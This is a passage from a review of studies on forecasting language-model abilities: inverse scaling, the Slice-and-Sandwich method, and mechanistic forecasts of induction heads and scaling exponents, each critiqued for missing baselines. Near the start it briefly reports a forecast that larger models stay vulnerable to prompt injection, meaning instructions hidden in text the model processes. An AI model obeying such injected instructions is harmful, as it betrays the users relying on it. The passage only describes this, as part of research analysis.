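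McKenzie and colleagues also obtained some results for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, after the contest had ended. GPT-4 did well on Hindsight Neglect, a logic task, choosing useful information, and simple algebra with misleading examples. It had mixed results on breaking a repeated pattern, and it scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. These results roughly fit their view that larger models should do better on tasks with distractors or misleading examples, while performance on tasks with strong priors is harder to predict. But the logic task belongs to the unwanted-imitation group, for which they had no firm expectation, and they already knew the results when they wrote the paper.

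Their one forecast about later models was that larger ones would probably remain more vulnerable to prompt injection, where text that a model is supposed to process also contains instructions. They added that developers might fix this by marking instructions differently from other text during training.

GPT-4's scores are not a reliable basis for predicting how 2026 models will score, partly because later models often reason before they answer, which alone can change the direction of a trend. When Wei and colleagues gave PaLM one worked example with the reasoning written out, the model's NeQA scores over the four sizes became 53.7%, 52.7%, 69.3% and 89.0%. The dip at 62 billion parameters disappeared, even though the models and questions were the same. A directional forecast is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompt and whether the model may reason first.

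### Slicing a flat score

U-shaped curves may also help forecast abrupt jumps. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 public models on six multiple-choice tasks with emergent capabilities. They grouped the questions by difficulty and found that overall performance was flat before the jump because two opposing trends cancelled out. Performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. The overall score began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easy questions started to improve again.

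They explain the hard questions with the distractor-task hypothesis. One hard MMLU question asks in which direction heat "doesn't" flow without external energy. The smaller models gave an average probability of 18% to the correct answer and 29% to the answer that would be right without the negation. For the easy questions, they point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's errors fall, rise and fall again as it grows.

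They turned this into a forecasting method called *Slice-and-Sandwich*:

1. Keep only the models below a threshold of compute, before the jump. For MMLU this was about 3 × 10²² operations.
2. Score each answer by −(1 − p)², where p is the probability on the correct option after rescaling the options to add up to one. Zero is perfect.
3. Sort the questions by the small models' average score and split them into three equal groups.
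4. Fit a polynomial of degree 5 in log compute to the easy group and one of degree 2 to the hard group, and ignore the middle group.
5. Extend both curves and average them.
6. Convert the result to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the small models.

Wu and Lo compared Slice-and-Sandwich with a sigmoid fitted to the small models' accuracy. On MMLU, only Slice-and-Sandwich forecast the coming rise. On arithmetic, the sigmoid's forecast was decent but missed the acceleration. On a set of analogy questions, the sigmoid was flat, while Slice-and-Sandwich forecast a jump that was somewhat too large. Their main comparison relies on plots instead of an error score, so it suggests that the method can get the direction right where a sigmoid fails, but it doesn't show how much smaller the errors are.

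The test was also not a true forecast, because Wu and Lo picked each threshold by eye from a plot that included the larger models and chose the polynomials to suit the shapes they had already seen. The choice of polynomial strongly affects the forecast, since a parabola that has passed its lowest point can only go up. The method forecast badly with polynomials of degree 4 or 6 for the hard questions, or degree 7 for the easy ones. With a slightly lower threshold, it also failed on MMLU unless they reduced the easy group's polynomial to degree 3. The number of groups made little difference.

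Sorting the questions by the small models' results may create part of the pattern. If those models were all guessing, the questions they happened to miss would make up the "hard" group, and the next model to guess would do better on them just by scoring at chance. The same effect would look like a decline in the easy group, so it can't explain why performance rose there too. Wu and Lo could check for this effect by sorting the questions with half of the small models and fitting the curves to the other half.

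## How mechanistic forecasts have fared

An explanation of how a small model works can help forecast a larger one only if the larger one works the same way. Researchers have checked whether it does for a few simple mechanisms, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They have also used mechanisms to forecast how fast loss falls, when an ability appears during training, and which rule a model will follow on unfamiliar inputs.

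### Do mechanisms persist as models grow?

One of the simplest mechanisms is the *previous-token head*, an attention head that attends to the token just before the current one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked these heads through the training of Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine random seeds per size. At 16 points in training, Trott ran each model on sentences from ten English stories and recorded the highest share of attention that any head put on the preceding token.

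Strong previous-token heads appeared in models of every size after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A curve with the training step as its only input explained 95% of the variation across all models. In larger models the heads formed slightly earlier and reached a higher peak. Their position was less regular. In the smallest models they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others, and their positions had little in common across model sizes.

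Someone who had studied the three smaller sizes could therefore have forecast that the largest would have these heads and roughly when they would appear, but not where. Trott made no forecast. A mechanistic forecast of the timing would have had a strong baseline to beat, because anyone who had seen the earlier plots could have guessed about 1,000 steps again and been nearly right. To do better, it would have had to predict the small differences between sizes. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not test whether the models' predictions depend on them.

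A *circuit* is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) measured how concentrated three circuits are in two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Venkatesh disabled attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of the model's performance.

| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
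|---|---|---|
| Naming who received a gift | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | none found, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts that all three models know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

(For the smallest Qwen model on facts, the paper's table gives one head but its text gives eight.)

Model family predicts these numbers much better than size does. Venkatesh attributes this to Qwen2.5's grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some parameters, so damage to the shared part disrupts them all. But the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and recipe, and comparing only two families can't separate these causes. Part of the gap may also come from the counting, since damage to one shared part in these Qwen models affects six or seven heads at once.

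Venkatesh's results show how a forecast could go wrong within a single model family, though Venkatesh made no forecasts and fitted no trends. For the gift task, the most important head was in the last layer of the smallest Qwen model and in the first layer of the other two. A researcher who expected the head to stay where it was in the next smaller model would have been wrong about the 1.5-billion-parameter model but right about the 7-billion-parameter one.

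### An exponent from the statistics of text

A mechanistic hypothesis can also concern the training text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the exponent that describes how steeply a language model's loss falls as it trains on more text. Their forecast is across amounts of data rather than model scale, and they used models large enough that size didn't hold back performance. It is still relevant because they derived the exponent from two measured properties of text instead of fitting it to the loss curve.

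The argument has four steps:

1. A token's correlation with the tokens before it weakens with distance. At a distance of n tokens it is proportional to n^(−β).
2. A training set of P tokens gives only a noisy picture of these correlations, with noise proportional to 1/√P. A model can use a correlation only if it stands out from the noise. Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives the longest usable distance, n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).
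3. The next token becomes easier to predict as the visible context grows. With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty is above its floor by an amount proportional to n^(−γ).
4. If the model quickly learns to use everything within the distance n*, then n* alone determines how far its loss is above the floor. Substituting n* into step 3 gives

loss − floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

The fourth step assumes something about the network as well as the text, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks. They checked it on contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the models learned to use the available context faster than the overall loss fell.

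They measured both exponents on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much data should let a model use context 3.7 times as long, which would shrink the gap between its loss and the floor by about 35%. On WikiText, the gap should shrink by about 28%, with a plausible range of 23% to 32%.

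To test this prediction, Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 and Llama from scratch on different amounts of text. They fitted slopes to the observed losses, starting with the smallest training sets and adding larger ones. On WikiText, the 95% interval for the slope overlapped the predicted range even with all eight training sets included. On TinyStories, the overlap held for fits to as many as ten of the twelve smallest training sets. The WikiText prediction is uncertain by 18%, so overlap is a lenient standard there.

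A second test compared the loss curves for each context length. After rescaling by the measured γ and β, the curves should all coincide, and they mostly did. The exception was the Llama-style model on TinyStories, whose curves lined up better with β between 0.6 and 0.7. Those values would put the exponent between 0.23 and 0.27, although the model's overall loss still agreed with 0.185.

Cagnetta and colleagues say that their theory has no free parameters, which is true in the sense that they fitted nothing to the overall loss curve. But they estimated γ from the losses of the model trained on the most text, because there are far too many possible contexts to count. Under a strict split, the forecaster would have to estimate γ from models trained on less text. This might work, since the estimates stabilized as the data grew and agreed across architectures. The theory also gives only the steepness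 of the curve, so forecasting an actual loss still requires training some models to find the level and the floor.

The missing baseline is a power law fitted to the smaller training sets and extended to the larger ones. It would probably forecast the losses at least as well as the theory, because its slope is fitted to the data. The theory's advantage is that it could be adjusted very little. If the observed exponent had been 0.3, the power law would have fitted just as well and the theory would have failed. It is uncertain how far the result extends, because the longest usable distance in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, while current models read contexts of more than 100,000.

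### Warning time

Other forecasts are about when an ability will appear during a single training run. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) forecast when *induction heads* would appear. These heads let a model continue a repeated sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. An induction head relies on a previous-token head to mark each token with the one before it, so the previous-token head should form first and give some warning.

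Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on a highly repetitive artificial language. For each model, Howe recorded when a previous-token head appeared and when the model became clearly able to copy repeated text. The rival signal was the step at which training loss fell below a fixed value. Howe chose that value with hindsight to make the signal perform as well as possible.

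The two signals ranked the runs equally well by when the ability would appear, each with a rank correlation of 0.977. But the previous-token head gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the time until the ability appeared, while the loss threshold gave 50. In the worst case, the loss crossed the threshold 25 steps after the ability had appeared. Warning time is therefore worth reporting alongside accuracy, because a signal that changes at the same time as the ability can rank runs perfectly without forecasting anything. Howe had registered rank correlation as the only measure of success, and reports the tie as a failed prediction.

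Howe turned the signal into a forecast by adding 975 steps to the time of the alarm, and used half of the runs to set 90% conformal intervals. These intervals were 300 steps wide and contained all 15 outcomes in the other half. An existing formula predicts the timing from settings such as batch size and gives the same answer for all 30 runs, so the natural baseline is a constant. A constant interval wide enough to contain every outcome would have spanned 1,750 steps. The forecast's much narrower intervals show that the previous-token head carried information about individual runs.

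Howe then froze the rule and tested it on new runs. It covered all 10 outcomes in a wider network with less repetition and 9 of 10 in a different artificial language. The rule failed when training speed changed, because halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm consistently came about 84% of the way to the event, so the fixed delay was replaced with a ratio. The new interval ran from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time and contained all five outcomes at a learning rate not previously used in the study.

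Those five successes are less impressive than the earlier ones. For an alarm at step 5,500, which is typical of the first 30 runs, the new interval is 1,375 steps wide, not much narrower than the constant's 1,750. The new interval's advantage is that it applies to runs whose timing differs by a factor of three, which no single constant could cover.

A long warning is of little use if the alarm also goes off for models that never develop induction heads. Howe therefore trained models that could not develop them, either because their text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. There were no false alarms. To try to provoke some, Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition. Previous-token heads formed in all ten of the models that could not learn induction, and each was a false alarm.

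A previous-token head is a necessary part of the circuit but has other uses, so its appearance alone doesn't mean an induction head will follow. When Howe also required early signs of copying at the same moment, the false alarms in the trap language disappeared and the median warning was 1,900 steps.

Earlier experiments on *grokking* had already given Howe reason to distrust long warnings. In grokking, a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training examples. One internal signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but on new runs it raised false alarms and turned out mostly to detect whether Howe had intervened in the training.

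The main comparison doesn't include a curve fitted to the early part of each run's loss, which could have given a forecast as early as the previous-token head did. The study also covers only one ability, which has a known precursor, and most of its models are tiny. Most importantly, the warning signal comes from the same run that is being forecast. A split by model scale would remove that signal, as well as NeuNeu's early scores.

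### A frozen ratio on public models

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, made a similar forecast for the public Pythia models, starting from a theory of why abilities appear suddenly. In this theory, a circuit forms when its last missing parts fall into place together by chance, and an incomplete circuit brings no benefit. The expected wait then grows exponentially with the number of parts K. If the first part to form is the precursor, the theory gives

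time until the ability appears / time until the precursor appears = e^(β(K−1)),

where β is a constant to be fitted.

Induction needs two parts, a previous-token head and an induction head. Dong estimated the ratio between their formation times at 1.241 from five Pythia models, then used that fixed value to forecast the timing in six other models. All six forecasts were within 25% of the actual timing, the limit Dong had set in advance, and the median error was 5%. OLMo-1B, a model from another developer, had a ratio of 1.244. Howe's ratio was about 1.19, which is close given that the two studies define both events differently.

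The held-out models make this an easier test than it sounds. Five of the six were Pythia models trained on the same text with duplicates removed, and only the sixth, with 1 billion parameters, was outside the range of sizes used for fitting. Dong also used the time at which the precursor appeared in each held-out model, so the forecast covered only the last fifth of the wait.

Dong tested 200 random heads as placebos and got an error of 42.5%, compared with 8.7% for the real precursor. This is good evidence that the choice of head matters, but a random head is a very weak baseline. Howe found that induction appeared in all five Pythia models examined, which had 70 to 410 million parameters, between the same two saved checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000. Always guessing step 680 for these models would give an error of at most a third, which is lower than the error from the random heads.

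The missing baseline is therefore a constant, such as the average time of the event in the five fitted models. It might have come close to Dong's 5% error without using any internal measurements of the new models. The same doubt applies to a simpler version of the forecast, which used a single attention score at step 512 and had a median error of 12.8%. By that step, every model Howe examined was less than 500 steps from the event.

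One success with a two-part circuit is also weak evidence that the wait grows exponentially with K. For a four-part circuit, the same β implies a ratio of 1.241³, or about 1.9, and Dong measured 2.1 for a circuit that keeps track of names. Dong made this comparison after the fact and acknowledges that a straight line or a power law would fit about as well over such a small range of K.

In another test, Dong measured the effects of several training settings one at a time, held those estimates fixed, and used them to predict the results of three untried combinations. The errors were 1.3%, 8.4% and 112%. The 112% error occurred where the share of relevant training text was only just enough for the ability to form. A good forecast would be most valuable there, because a small change decides whether the ability appears at all.

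Dong also reports a case in which extrapolating a trend across model size would have failed. The ability to learn labels from a few examples in the prompt never appeared in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, but it appeared at about step 12,400 with 160 million parameters, step 3,933 with 410 million and step 3,822 with 1 billion. A power law through the 160- and 410-million results would have forecast about step 1,300 for the 1-billion model. Dong's explanation is that a model barely large enough for a circuit learns it late, while all comfortably larger models take about the same time. That fits the levelling off, but Dong didn't use it to forecast the 1-billion result, and repeating the 410-million figure would have given a forecast only 3% too high.

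### Luck in a single run

Dong presents the induction forecasts as a counterexample to Baherwani and colleagues, who found that the same ability appears at different times, or not at all, depending on the random seed. The two results are compatible, because Dong and Howe both wait until the precursor has formed, and by then the seed has already had much of its effect. Someone who forecasts a large model from small ones has to do so before the seed has had any effect on the large model.

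Baherwani and colleagues saw the same dependence on the seed in three tasks besides the copying task described earlier, including one that requires keeping track of names. This limits how good any forecast of a single run can be. Suppose that 7 in 10 runs at a given size acquire an ability. Even a forecaster with a perfect theory can only say "70%", for an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Always answering "50%" scores 0.25, so the perfect theory improves the score by only 0.04. One training run also can't show whether 70% was a better forecast than 50% or 90%.

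Luck matters less once a model is well above the size a task requires, as results at the two largest sizes showed on the copying task. It matters most near the size at which an ability first appears, which is where people most want a forecast. Training several models at the held-out size would help, but Howe points out that the largest developers have only one run of each model.

In experiments with two artificial tasks, Baherwani and colleagues found that dividing the attention layers of networks of the same width into more heads generally sped up learning, until each head became too small for the task. They made no forecasts, but if this holds for language models, someone who knows how many heads two equally large models have could forecast which will acquire an ability first. A curve fitted to size or compute would give the same forecast for both models.

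### Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used a model's internals to forecast which rule it would follow on a new kind of input. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could fit the training data perfectly by checking either that there were equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses or that they were properly nested. The training data contained no strings for which the two rules give different answers, such as "())(".

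Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, distinguished places where nesting had broken down from other places. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But about a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head.

The baseline forecast used only the model's depth, number of heads and weight decay. The table gives each method's AUROC, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

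| Forecast based on | Models held out at random | Models with unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Nesting heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Li and colleagues found that the settings alone gave the best forecasts when there were similar models to learn from. When they held out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, the settings became almost useless, while the internal signals kept much of their value. Supporters of mechanistic forecasting would hope to see the same pattern across scale, with internal signals giving better forecasts than extrapolation where the old trend no longer applies.

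The third row weakens the case for the hypothesis, though. The general statistics, such as how widely each head spreads its attention, can be computed without knowing about nesting, yet they gave slightly better forecasts than the nesting heads. The advantage over the settings therefore came from access to the held-out models' internals. The hypothesis made the forecast easier to interpret but no more accurate.

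A good forecast also did not mean that Li and colleagues had found the cause of the behaviour. When they replaced the attention patterns with uniform attention, models with one common type of nesting head followed the nesting rule more often, so those heads had been working against the rule they predicted. In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn English statements into questions. A similar kind of head predicted their behaviour with an AUROC of 0.76, but disabling it made almost no difference.

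These results are more encouraging than those of Karvonen and colleagues, whose tools for reading model internals didn't improve predictions about edited prompts. But the parentheses models had at most three layers, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether a forecast built on smaller models would hold for larger ones.

### Testing on larger models

None of these studies builds both a mechanistic forecast and a trend curve from small models and then compares their accuracy on larger models. The table shows how close each study comes to doing this.

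| Study | What differs in the held-out cases | Baseline used | Baseline missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trott | no forecast | none | trend in timing against size |
| Venkatesh | no forecast | none | trend within each family |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | amount of training text | none | power law fitted to smaller training sets |
| Howe | seed, training settings, language | loss threshold, constant time | curve fitted to early loss |
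| Dong | training text, one larger model | random heads | constant time, trend in timing against size |
| Baherwani and colleagues | no forecast | none | trend in learning time against size |
| Li and colleagues | depth and weight decay | model settings | trend fitted to smaller models |

Dong's forecast for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model comes fairly close, but it relied on a signal from that model and was not compared with a trend extrapolation. Wu and Lo did compare their Slice-and-Sandwich method with a sigmoid on larger models, but they chose its settings after seeing those models' results.

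Researchers could run a small version of the full comparison with the models that Baherwani and colleagues used, but on new tasks, because the results on the old ones are already public. One forecaster would plot learning time against model size for each task, using the models with up to 70 million parameters, and extend the line to larger sizes. Another would use a hypothesis about the attention patterns that the task requires. Both would forecast how many of the ten 410-million-parameter runs learn each task, and when. Having ten runs at the held-out size would make it much easier to distinguish a bad forecast from chance variation between runs.
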